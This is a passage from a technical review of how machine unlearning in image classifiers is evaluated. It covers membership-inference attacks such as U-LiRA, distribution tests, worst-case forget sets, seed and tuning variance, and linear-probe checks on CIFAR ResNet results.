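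6. Run x through the network under attack, rescale the output to get a score o, and calculate

P(forgotten) = N(o; μ_f, σ_f²) / [ N(o; μ_f, σ_f²) + N(o; μ_n, σ_n²) ].

N is the height of the fitted normal curve at o. The formula gives the two possibilities equal prior probability. The attack labels x as forgotten when the result is above one half. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two curves would be the same and the result would be one half for every image.

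The table applies the formula to the two dogs, with invented numbers throughout.

| Image (invented) | Forgotten: mean, deviation | Never seen: mean, deviation | Output of the attacked network | Curve heights | P(forgotten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual dog | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 92%, so o = 2.44 | 0.792 and 0.061 | 93% |
| Typical dog | 5.0, 0.6 | 4.9, 0.6 | 99.3%, so o = 5.0 | 0.665 and 0.656 | 50% |

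The network is less confident about the unusual dog, but that is the image U-LiRA identifies, because a score of 2.44 is common among networks that have unlearned the picture and rare among networks that were never trained on it.

U-LiRA also detects over-forgetting. If an unlearning method pushed the typical dog's score down to 1, the image would be easy to identify, because networks that never saw it score about 4.9.

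### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They then ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, which produced 10,240 unlearned networks per method. Every forget set contained 200 images from class 5 (dogs). They used half of the networks as shadow models, 128 for each curve of each image, and attacked the other half.

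They tested fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, CF-k, EU-k, ℓ1-sparse and SCRUB, and searched for good settings for each. They did not test SSD or SalUn.

Their basic attack, like Cadet and colleagues' attack, fits a logistic regression to the losses on forgotten and unseen images. It was the most accurate of the single-rule attacks they tried. It had an advantage over U-LiRA because they fitted it to labelled outputs from the network under attack.

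Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse, the strongest methods, reduced the basic attack's accuracy to below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the basic attack's, so where the basic attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score roughly 58% to 62%. U-LiRA did better than the basic attack against all seven methods, though the methods ranked similarly under both.

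Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to how unlearning methods decide when to stop. SCRUB's rewinding step, for example, relies on the average error on the forget set. But some images take longer to unlearn than others, so at any stopping point the method has unlearned some too little and others too much. These errors can cancel out in an average, and a single-rule attack may miss them.

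They also tried stopping unlearning separately for each example, in an experiment with a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. They dropped a string from unlearning once the model's loss on it reached the average for models that had not been trained on it. But the loss on many of the dropped strings kept rising, because unlearning the other strings affected them too. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

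The CIFAR-10 networks in this study probably memorised more than usual. They trained on 25,000 images without random crops or flips and reached 73% test accuracy, compared with about 94% for the networks in the SalUn paper. The experiment is strong evidence that a basic attack can understate leakage, but its attack accuracies may not hold for better-trained networks.

An attacker with access to only one network also cannot be sure about a particular image. Hayes and colleagues chose an image for which the two curves were well separated and attacked 100 networks that had unlearned it. The networks differed only in the order of the training batches. U-LiRA was wrong about ten of them, labelling the image as never seen.

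### Risks to other images

Unlearning can make some images easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues calculated the average U-LiRA probability for each of the 5,000 dog images before and after unlearning. CF-k hardly changed it for most images. The other methods lowered it for most, but every method raised it for some.

The retained images also became more vulnerable to the attack. After NegGrad+, the attack was more successful on nearly 70% of the retained dog images. SCRUB, ℓ1-sparse and CF-k also increased the risk for a substantial share of them, probably because these methods all train further on the retain set, so the network fits those images even more closely.

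SalUn also trains on the retain set and could have the same side effect, whereas SSD does no further training. Neither method has a published result on this test. The average gap would not reveal the problem because it uses the retain set only to measure accuracy. A network that overfits those images can still match the retrained model's 100%.

Hayes and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the retain set with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one image. This would protect people who never asked for deletion, but the noise would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

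### Later tests

Mirlach and colleagues found a similar difference between attacks after removing 1% of the training images from a classifier with 94% test accuracy. They used RMIA, which compares an image with other images and with reference models, and SMIA. Both scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 50% means the attack cannot separate the two groups.

| Model | RMIA | Above retrained | SMIA | Above retrained |
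|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.11% | 10.13 | 59.99% | 9.21 |
| Retrained | 49.98% | 0 | 50.78% | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 57.95% | 7.97 | 57.39% | 6.61 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.78% | 4.80 | 52.42% | 1.64 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 53.89% | 3.91 | 52.03% | 1.25 |

As in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the two attacks do about equally well on the original model and differ more after unlearning. For fine-tuning and ℓ1-sparse, the gap from the retrained model is about three times as large with RMIA as with SMIA. With SMIA alone, fine-tuning would appear to be within about 1.6 points of retraining, which is close to the variation between runs.

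Two other methods, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, seem to resist U-LiRA. Cadet and colleagues concluded this after running the attack on the methods that had done best in their main benchmark, using ResNets on CIFAR-10. They made 64 splits of the training data with ten forget sets each, which gave 640 unlearned models per method, and searched again for the best settings. They had also considered fine-tuning a strong candidate before this test, but they do not list it among the methods that resisted. They do not discuss a U-LiRA result for SalUn, and their benchmark did not include SSD.

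Approximate unlearning can therefore withstand per-image attacks, contrary to the pessimistic view that it always fails against them. Both successful methods disrupt the network and then train it on the retain set, which may erase traces of individual images more evenly than small adjustments do.

However, the attack used only 640 models, one-sixteenth of the 10,240 that Hayes and colleagues used in the earlier study. If each forget set was a tenth of the training data, an average image was forgotten in at most 64 models, and curves fitted to so few points are less precise. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose may therefore have withstood a weaker version of U-LiRA.

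An unlearning method can also defeat U-LiRA by producing scores that do not follow a normal distribution. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the scores of forgotten images formed two peaks. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, while a version that fitted a more flexible curve reached almost 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the flexible curve raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. A method that resists U-LiRA may therefore still leak information to an attacker who models the scores better.

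### Repeated deletion requests

Hayes et al. and Cadet et al. tested only one deletion request per network, but a company would receive requests over time and might have to unlearn from a network that had already unlearned other images. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi et al., 2024) tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing 1% of the training set at a time over about 40 rounds and using the same sequence of forget sets for every method.

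Bad Teacher soon reduced the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. The damage probably builds up because the network from each round becomes the "competent" teacher for the next. Other methods kept test accuracy steady or raised it. The comparison included random labelling, SCRUB+R, SSD, and SSD followed by fine-tuning.

These results cover only test accuracy, so they do not show whether the networks forgot anything. In separate privacy tests, Grimes and colleagues found that networks that resisted the basic attack did not necessarily resist stronger ones.

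Grimes and colleagues also argue against judging privacy by an attack's average accuracy, because each person cares about the worst that could happen to their own data. Suppose an attack identifies 20 of 1,000 forgotten images with certainty and guesses on the other 980 and on 1,000 unseen images. Its accuracy would be 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the 20 people whose images it identified would have no protection. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how many forgotten images an attack can identify while mistaking very few unseen images for forgotten ones.

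### Comparing whole distributions

U-LiRA uses one score per image. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) instead tested whether unlearned and retrained networks produce the same overall distribution of outputs. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used simplified versions of four methods, including SSD, to make it forget ten randomly chosen images.

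One of their tests uses the hockey-stick divergence, which is

HS(P ‖ Q) = max over g of ( E_P[g] − e^ε · E_Q[g] ), with 0 ≤ g ≤ 1.

P is the distribution for unlearned networks and Q for retrained networks. The function g can be read as an attacker's rule for flagging unlearned networks. The divergence is zero if no rule flags unlearned networks more than e^ε times as often as retrained ones. If it is zero in both directions, the best possible attack on a 50:50 choice has accuracy e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 50% for ε = 0 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1.

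This is a stricter standard than resisting any particular attack, because it covers every attack that uses the same outputs. But it proved too strict to be useful. The table shows how often each test rejected a method. A rejection counts against the method.

| Method | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
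| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labelling | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining with half as many steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with a different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The last two rows show retrained models, which never saw the forgotten images. With ε = 0, the test rejected them every time because it detected harmless differences in training. Even with ε = 0.1, it rejected them more often than it rejected SSD.

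Ribero and colleagues therefore added the original model to the comparison. Their three-sample test rejects a method if its networks are closer to the original model than to the retrained one:

MMD(unlearned, retrained) > MMD(unlearned, original).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. The MMD test accepted both kinds of retraining but rejected SSD in every trial. SSD can fail this test and still do well with ε = 0.1. Removing ten images probably changes a network little, so the original and retrained models are close together, and SSD can be near both but slightly nearer the original. The failure also fits the results of Bai and colleagues, in which SSD hardly changed a network meant to forget a random sample.

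The three-sample test is also lenient because a method would pass with a distance of 10 from the retrained model and 11 from the original, even though it resembled neither. Random labelling passed, but it often over-forgets, and the test does not rule out over-forgetting. Ribero and colleagues warn that their versions of the unlearning methods are too simple to support a ranking.

### What a cheaper audit can establish

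The main objections to U-LiRA are that it takes too much computation and assumes an unusually well-informed attacker. The attacker must know the developer's training procedure and unlearning method, and must have similar training data. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in most settings. They defend the assumption by arguing that privacy should hold in the worst case, and that papers on unlearning rarely specify which attacker their methods are meant to stop.

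A developer who audits their own network already has all this information, so the amount of computation is the more serious obstacle. Fan and colleagues report 2.66 minutes for a SalUn run, so 10,240 runs would take about 19 days on one graphics card, not counting any search for good settings. Grimes and colleagues estimate that an earlier version of the attack, by Kurmanji and colleagues, needs more than 2.5 million unlearning runs per method. This much computation may be feasible for a benchmark on small images, but a company that cannot afford to retrain its network once could not train hundreds of copies to check an unlearning method.

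Grimes and colleagues recommend an "offline" version of LiRA when the full attack is impractical. They consider it weaker than the full attack but much stronger than the basic one. Standard offline LiRA fits only the curve for networks that never saw an image, then checks whether the new network's score is unusual for that curve. The auditor can reuse the same shadow models for new images, and the version for unlearning needs only one unlearning run.

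If even the basic attack separates forgotten images from comparable unseen ones, the network treats the two groups differently and unlearning has failed to hide the forgotten images. A better attack may still expose those images when the basic one fails.

The basic attack may be good enough for choosing between methods, since it ranked the seven methods in much the same order as U-LiRA. But it cannot show how much leakage remains, or whether a particular person's image is still easy to identify.

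## How results move with the forget set, the seed and the tuning

When SalUn forgets 1% of CIFAR-10, its average gap from the retrained model can be 2.54 or 18.41 points, depending only on which images are forgotten. The choice of original model and the settings of the unlearning method can matter just as much. Most results tables cover only one choice of each of the three, so they don't show how the results would change with another.

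### Worst-case forget sets

The two SalUn figures come from *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which searched for difficult forget sets. Fan and Liu are also the first two names on the SalUn paper. *Challenging Forgets* argues that scores on random forget sets vary from draw to draw and don't show how badly a method can do.

Let z_i be 1 if image i is in the forget set and 0 if it is not, and let w_u(z) be the network's weights after it unlearns the set that z selects. For a forget set of m images, the search aims to

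minimise over z: Σ_i z_i ℓ_i(w_u(z)) + γ Σ_i z_i², with Σ_i z_i = m,

where ℓ_i is the loss on image i. The first sum is small when the network still classifies the selected images confidently after an attempt to unlearn them. The second term has a very small weight γ and stabilises the search. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so Fan and colleagues let z_i take any value between 0 and 1 and improve it in rounds:

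1. Start from a random selection.
2. Unlearn it for ten epochs, lowering the loss on the unselected images and raising it on the selected ones.
3. Reduce each z_i in proportion to ℓ_i + 2γz_i, so that images with a high loss drop out, then adjust the values so that they still add up to m.
4. After 20 rounds, keep the m images with the largest z_i.

Step 3 should also account for how a change in the selection would change the unlearned weights, but this requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute. The search avoids them by using only the sign of each gradient in step 2. A tiny change in z almost never flips a sign, so this part of the calculation is zero.

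The resulting worst-case sets are very different from random ones. A ResNet-18 retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.28% of the removed images, and the membership attack labelled 12.86% of them as unseen. For the worst-case 10%, both figures were 0.00%. Fan and colleagues found such sets containing up to 34% of the training data, with the retrained model misclassifying none of the removed images.

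The table shows how the average gap changes from random to worst-case sets. They tested SCRUB only at 10%.

| Method | 1% forgotten | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.67 → 4.36 | 2.29 → 1.55 | 2.00 → 1.37 | 2.46 → 1.95 |
| EU-k | 4.07 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 2.21 | 4.04 → 3.28 | 4.39 → 4.75 |
| CF-k | 4.87 → 0.24 | 4.55 → 0.08 | 4.36 → 0.08 | 4.95 → 0.09 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 1.66 → 3.62 | 2.66 → 1.57 | 2.31 → 1.72 | 3.06 → 1.58 |
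| SCRUB | | | 9.91 → 0.82 | |
| Random labelling | 8.33 → 21.36 | 5.92 → 24.08 | 4.38 → 24.88 | 2.95 → 25.74 |
| Boundary Expanding | 4.72 → 8.83 | 3.26 → 41.74 | 4.28 → 34.70 | 11.61 → 38.48 |
| Boundary Shrink | 4.72 → 8.14 | 3.22 → 44.82 | 6.84 → 37.22 | 19.12 → 43.38 |
| SalUn | 2.54 → 18.41 | 1.44 → 23.44 | 1.89 → 24.51 | 1.91 → 25.29 |

With 10% forget sets, SalUn has the smallest gap of the nine methods on random sets but only the sixth smallest on worst-case sets, while CF-k moves from sixth to first.

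SalUn's average gap rises only because of the attack. On the worst-case 1%, its gaps are 0.00 points for UA, 0.05 for retain accuracy, 1.00 for test accuracy and 72.59 for the non-member rate, an average of 18.41. Without the non-member rate, the average gap is smaller on the worst-case set (0.35) than on random ones (1.91). SalUn's network still classified every forgotten image correctly, but the attack labelled 72.59% of them as unseen, compared with none for the retrained model. SalUn had made the network unsure about images that a retrained model would recognise with full confidence. Its results in Li and colleagues' test with the 1,000 lowest-loss images followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, SalUn also made the network misclassify many forgotten images. With the worst-case 10% forgotten, it misclassified 44.76% of them, compared with 0.13% for the retrained model.

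The search unlearns by raising the loss, which might have favoured sets that are hard to unlearn by relabelling. Fan and colleagues therefore repeated it with random labelling in step 2. SalUn's gap on the new worst-case 10% was 25.00, so the search's unlearning method does not explain the result.

The small gaps in the upper half of the table are weaker evidence than they look. A retrained model treats these images just as the original model does, so a method that changed nothing would score almost perfectly. CF-k has the smallest gaps and changes almost nothing. After CF-k was applied to random sets, the network misclassified only 0.02% of the images it was meant to forget. Worst-case sets are a good test for over-forgetting, but they cannot detect under-forgetting.

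### What makes an image hard to forget

The images in the worst-case sets are largely redundant. Fan and colleagues trained networks only on the remaining images, and test accuracy was about as good as with established methods for choosing a small but sufficient training set. On CIFAR-100, networks trained without the worst-case 5% or 10% were more accurate than one trained on all the images. In a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, blond women made up a large part of the worst-case set. Blond hair and female faces usually appear together in that dataset, so a network can learn the combination from the other photographs.

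Fan and colleagues suggest that researchers should reconsider retraining as the definition of exact unlearning, because even retraining cannot "unlearn" these sets. That seems to misread the result. The retrained network never trained on the images and classifies them correctly because it has seen similar ones, so the images had very little influence to remove.

They also reversed the search to find the "easiest" 10% to forget, which a retrained model handles much worse than the original does. It misclassified 43.18% of these images, and the attack labelled 67.72% as unseen. All eight methods they tested had a larger average gap on these sets than on random ones:

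| Method | Worst-case 10% | Random 10% | "Easiest" 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.37 | 2.00 | 9.10 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 1.72 | 2.31 | 10.48 |
| Random labelling | 24.88 | 4.38 | 11.40 |
| SalUn | 24.51 | 1.89 | 11.94 |
| CF-k | 0.08 | 4.36 | 27.24 |

"Easy" here means that retraining changes the predictions a lot, which makes the retrained model hard to imitate. After SalUn, the network misclassified only 16.76% of these images, so by UA it had forgotten less than the retrained model. But the attack labelled 88.71% of them as unseen, which is more than for the retrained model and suggests too much forgetting.

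Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Unlearning Hard and What to Do About It*, found that unlearning became harder as either of two properties of the forget set increased. One is memorisation, which is how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if it trained on that image. The other is entanglement, which is how far the forget set and the retain set overlap in the network's internal features. They tested each property with forget sets built to isolate it. They propose splitting a forget set into more uniform groups and unlearning each group with a suitable method.

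In these terms, the network has barely memorised the worst-case images and has strongly memorised many of the "easiest" ones. A random sample of CIFAR-10 contains many ordinary, barely memorised images and a few unusual, strongly memorised ones. A method can therefore score well on average across the sample even if it over-forgets the ordinary images and under-forgets the unusual ones.

### Forgetting a class from a few examples

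Class forgetting usually assumes that the developer has every image of the class. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) tests the case where only a few of those images are available but the network still has to forget the whole class.

The paper's own method, UnAct, uses no gradients or labels. In ResNet-18, it ranks the 512 channels of the last block by their average activation on the available images, then shrinks the weights leading into and out of the top channels. It can repeat this for up to 20 rounds. It selects a fixed share of the channels, so the number of images does not affect the size of each edit.

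Muizz and colleagues scored each method by Δ, the sum of its test-accuracy gaps from the retrained model on the retained classes and on the forgotten class. An unedited CIFAR-10 network has a Δ of 93.72, almost all from the class it has not forgotten. The table gives averages over five CIFAR-10 classes. For SSD and its label-free variant, LFSSD, the researchers also calculated importances from the full training set.

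| Images available | SSD | SSD, α chosen again | LFSSD | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.85 | 89.26 | 84.34 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 89.85 | 87.47 | 67.07 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 85.35 | 77.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 33.76 | 31.20 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 51.39 | 8.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 25.12 | 23.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 (the whole class) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

SSD needed all the images in a class to forget it reliably. With fewer images, it collapsed the network for some classes, lowering retain accuracy by up to 85 points, and left other classes largely unforgotten. On CIFAR-100, SSD's Δ was 46.14 with five images and 0.51 with all 500. With five images, LFSSD did better than UnAct on CIFAR-100, with a Δ of 0.44 compared to 1.37.

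Muizz and colleagues retuned SSD's threshold α for each forget-set size, using a retrained model as the guide. This helped at some sizes, but SSD still failed with ten images or fewer. They searched only the range from 5 to 50 that the SSD paper reports, so a higher threshold might have prevented some of the collapses.

Averaging gradients within each batch, as the published SSD code does, may have contributed. Suppose a weight's gradients have a mean of zero and the same variance v on the forgotten class as on the rest. Its importance is about v/256 on the full data, with batches of 256, but v/5 on a single batch of five images. The second value is about 51 times the first, so SSD would shrink the weight even though it has no special connection to the class. Squaring each image's gradient separately would avoid this bias, but an estimate from five images would still be noisy.

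A simple baseline also makes UnAct's lead less impressive. Muizz and colleagues blocked the network's output for the forgotten class and changed nothing else. This gave a Δ of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 without using any images, so a low Δ is evidence only that the network no longer predicts the class.

### Variation between original models

Running Bad Teacher twice on the same network gives slightly different results because its training step is random. SSD has no training step, so Foster and colleagues report a spread of zero for whole classes, although the published code does vary between runs because of the batch averaging described earlier. A spread of zero shows only that repeating SSD on the same original model gives the same result, not what SSD would do to another network trained in the same way.

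Lanyon and colleagues measured this by training 75 ResNet-18 networks from different random seeds for each dataset and running each unlearning method ten times on every network. They removed five classes from CIFAR-100, five from CIFAR-20 and five subclasses from CIFAR-20. Their analysis splits the variance of a score into a part due to the original model, σ²_train, and a part due to randomness in unlearning, σ²_unlearn. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

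(1/I) · ( σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J ).

More runs on the same original model reduce only the variance between runs. For the published SSD code, retain accuracy in class forgetting had a variance of 120.0 between original models and 40.4 between runs on the same model. The average of ten runs on a single original model would therefore have a standard deviation of √(120.0 + 4.04) = 11.1 points, compared with √(160.4/10) = 4.0 points for one run on each of ten models.

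The table shows their average variances for class forgetting, converted to standard deviations in percentage points. "Models" is the variation between original models, and "runs" is the variation between repeated runs on the same model.

| Method | Forget accuracy, models | Forget accuracy, runs | Retain accuracy, models | Retain accuracy, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, published code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
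| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| LFSSD, published code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

SSD's figures average over very uneven classes, so its retain accuracy must have been fairly stable for some classes and extremely unstable for others. The figures still make small differences in the SSD paper hard to interpret, because its class-forgetting results come from a single original model.

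Lanyon and colleagues calculated how many original models a study would need for a 95% confidence interval two points wide. The average was 494 for SSD's retain accuracy. Bad Teacher needed 12 for forget accuracy and one for retain accuracy.

Repeating the unlearning run on the same original model can change results more than switching to a different original model. When random labelling was used to remove a subclass, forget accuracy varied by 6.6 points between runs on the same model and by 2.7 points between models.

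They also report that correcting SSD's code made its results more stable across original models. When whole classes were forgotten, this was true of retain accuracy, but the standard deviation of forget accuracy rose from 0.3 to 21.3 points. They had kept the published version's threshold, α = 10, with which the corrected method probably erases a class from some networks and leaves much of it in others. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the seed may therefore come from a badly chosen threshold, and better tuning might reduce it.

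The study did not include CIFAR-10 or SalUn. Cadet and colleagues included both and found that a method's performance could change from one original model to another, even with the same settings and data splits.

An average over trials can also hide a few complete failures. In *Challenging Forgets*, SCRUB's retain accuracy on random 10% forget sets averaged 88.31% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 19.78 points. Retain accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so at least one trial must have fallen far below the average. SCRUB's average gap of 9.91 on random sets, the largest of the nine methods, probably reflects such failures more than its usual performance.

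### How the studies chose their settings

Foster and colleagues tuned SSD only for forgetting rockets and the "vehicles 2" superclass, using 50 runs of an automated optimiser that tried values of α from 0.1 to 100 and λ from 0.1 to 5. They then used α = 10 and λ = 1 for every CIFAR task with ResNet-18. A developer would have to do something similar, since new requests will involve images that nobody tuned for. But reusing the same settings can cause failures that a separate search for each task would have avoided.

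Muizz and colleagues tuned SSD more thoroughly, trying 90 combinations on each dataset. The best α was 8 for CIFAR-10, 15 for CIFAR-20 and 50 for CIFAR-100. The range of α that works well can be narrow. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256 images, Δ was 8.53 at α = 6, 0.29 at α = 8 and 93.49 at α = 10, where SSD hardly changed the network.

SSD stopped working on CIFAR-20 at α = 20. This cut-off matches the highest possible importance ratio calculated earlier, which is 20 when forgetting a twentieth of the data and 10 when forgetting a tenth. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that batch averaging explains why Li and colleagues succeeded with a CIFAR-10 class, because Muizz and colleagues' version of SSD also averages over batches and did not exceed the limit. The way the code groups images into batches may explain the difference.

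Changing only the batch size can make SSD fail. At α = 10 and λ = 1, removing the "baby" class from CIFAR-100 left retain accuracy at 72.8% with batches of 64, 6.1% with 256 and 2.0% with 512. With settings tuned on five other classes, retain accuracy was 77.28%, close to the retrained model's 77.79%. Foster and colleagues' failure on this class was therefore due to tuning, and a paper that gives α and λ but not the batch size has not fully specified SSD.

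SalUn's developers tuned the learning rate and the share of trainable weights. *Challenging Forgets* searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and shares set by sparsity levels from 0.1 to 0.9. It also repeats an experiment from the SalUn paper, in which a ResNet-18 forgets a random 10% of CIFAR-10, over ten trials. Comparing the two papers' results shows how much the ranking depends on how the baselines are tuned.

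| Score | SalUn paper | *Challenging Forgets* |
|---|---|---|
| UA, retrained model | 5.24% | 5.28% |
| UA, fine-tuning | 0.63% | 5.08% |
| Average gap, fine-tuning | 3.78 | 2.00 |
| Average gap, SalUn | 1.15 | 1.89 |

Fine-tuning barely forgot in the earlier paper but almost matched the retrained model's UA in the later one, and SalUn's lead over it shrank from 2.63 points to 0.11. A higher learning rate is the most likely reason, since fine-tuning in the later paper also scored 2.54 points below the retrained model on retain accuracy and 3.36 points below it on test accuracy.

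Cadet and colleagues gave every method the same effort: three searches of 100 trials, each starting from a different original model. Each search minimised

⅓|RA_u − RA_r| + ⅓|FA_u − FA_r| + ⅓|VA_u − VA_r| + |2a − 1|,

where VA is accuracy on validation images, a is the accuracy of the basic attack, and the subscripts u and r again stand for the unlearned and retrained models. The best settings then went into the main comparison on all ten original models. This is the fairest protocol of the three for ranking methods, because none of them gets a more generous search than its rivals.

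### Tuning against a retrained model

The first three terms of that formula require a retrained model, and anyone who has one can use it instead of unlearning. The search also takes more computation than the retraining it is meant to avoid. In Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test with ResNet-18, SalUn ran 10.66 times as fast as retraining. If every trial took as long as the final run, 300 trials of SalUn would take as much computation as 28 retrainings, and 300 trials of fine-tuning would take as much as 58.

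The benchmark is still valid despite this circularity, but its scores show how closely each method can approach a retrained model when someone tunes it to match that model. A developer who has no retrained model to tune against should expect worse results, particularly from methods that work only within a narrow range of settings.

A developer could also retrain once, tune a method against the result, and keep the settings for many later requests. This depends on how well the settings transfer. Muizz and colleagues found that settings chosen on five classes also worked on three others for SSD, LFSSD and UnAct. Settings transferred much less reliably between datasets. When they chose settings on the other two datasets, SSD's Δ was 31.23 on CIFAR-10 and 32.42 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.37 and 3.46 for UnAct.

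### Choosing settings without a retrained model

For class forgetting, we know in advance that a retrained model will have zero accuracy on the missing class. Muizz and colleagues therefore tried keeping only the settings that bring forget accuracy to zero, then picking the one with the highest retain accuracy. Across three methods and three datasets, this rule chose the same settings as a search with a retrained model in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, UnAct's Δ on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.08 to 0.11. The rule still needs labelled images of the retained classes, and in this experiment both the rule and the final scores used the test set. It also favours blocking the output for the class, since that satisfies the rule just as well.

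The adaptive version of SSD also needs no retrained model, since it uses only the size of the forget set. For random samples, held-out images can replace the retrained model, as they do in SCRUB's rewinding step. A developer could similarly adapt Cadet and colleagues' formula by using the original model's retain accuracy as the target for the retain set and its validation accuracy as the target for both the validation and forget sets. The formula's attack term already has a fixed target. Cadet and colleagues did not test this substitution, but in their CIFAR-100 experiment with ResNet-18, these targets would have been off by only one or two points.

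Error on held-out images is a suitable target for error on the forget set only if the forget set is random, and real deletion requests may not be. In *Challenging Forgets*, the model retrained without the worst-case 10% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.34% of the test images but none of the removed ones. The model retrained without the "easiest" 10% misclassified 6.85% of the test images and 43.18% of the removed ones. A developer who used test error as the target would over-forget the first set and leave most of the second set's influence in place.

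## What survives inside the network

An unlearned network can match a retrained one on accuracy and attack scores even if its earlier layers still separate the forgotten class from the others, because those scores depend only on the network's outputs. To find what the network retains, researchers examine its internal features, test it on altered copies of the forgotten images, or measure how quickly it relearns the images.

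### Linear probes and prototypes

ResNet-18 turns an image x into a list of 512 numbers, its features φ(x). The last layer then computes a score for each class,

score_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k,

and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The row w_k holds the 512 weights for class k, and b_k is a constant.

A network can stop predicting a class even though its features still distinguish that class. Suppose a network has two features, and airplanes have feature values near (4, 1). If the final layer's weights are (1, 0) for airplane and (0, 1) for ship, an airplane image scores about 4 for airplane and 1 for ship. If unlearning changes the airplane weights to (−1, 0), the scores become about −4 and 1, and the network classifies every airplane as a ship. The features are still near (4, 1), so anyone with access to them can pick out the airplanes.

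A linear probe tests whether information about the forgotten class survives inside the network. The researcher freezes the network and replaces its last layer with a new one trained on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. The probe's accuracy on new images of that class measures how well a flat boundary in feature space can separate those images from the other classes.

Prototype recovery needs fewer images than a probe and no training. The researcher averages the features of a few images, often five, from the forgotten class, then assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. This works only if the features of the forgotten class form a compact group, whereas a probe can also detect a scattered class if some direction separates it from the others.

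Both tests need access to the features and to labelled examples of the forgotten class. They measure what the network can still do with a class, not whether it remembers particular photographs. They are also of little use for studying random-sample forgetting, where every class remains in the retain set.

### Probe results on CIFAR

Gao, Unal and colleagues applied both kinds of test to seven unlearning methods on ResNet-18 in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026). They removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn and five separate CIFAR-100 classes, and fitted the probes on the full training set. Instead of five-image prototypes, they used the average of each whole class, which they call the nearest class centre. The table gives average accuracy on test images of the forgotten class. SVD unlearning edits the weights to suppress feature directions specific to that class.

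| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% | 74.40% | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | 47.06% | 0.00% | 85.20% | 70.40% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% | 93.70% | 0.00% | 77.80% | 85.60% |
| Random labelling | 0.00% | 92.49% | 80.25% | 0.00% | 79.00% | 87.20% |
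| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 62.72% | 3.80% | 73.60% | 71.00% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% | 55.30% | 0.20% | 72.40% | 72.40% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 67.09% | 52.00% | 0.00% | 67.20% | 41.40% |
| SVD unlearning | 0.00% | 61.80% | 34.54% | 0.00% | 67.00% | 64.80% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.67% | 89.71% | 89.63% | 53.20% | 73.80% | 73.20% |

After SalUn, the CIFAR-10 network never predicts the forgotten class, yet a probe on its features recognises that class almost as well as a probe on the original model. In the retrained row, a probe recognises 77% of airplane images even though the network was trained without any, because features learned from the other classes carry over to new ones. Only the 15 percentage points by which SalUn exceeds this baseline suggest that it left information about the forgotten class in the network.

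Gao and colleagues treat lower probe accuracy as better and suggest that a method could outperform retraining by this measure. If the aim is to match a retrained model, SCRUB comes closest on CIFAR-10, and NegGrad+ removes too much, with probe accuracy ten points below the retrained model's.

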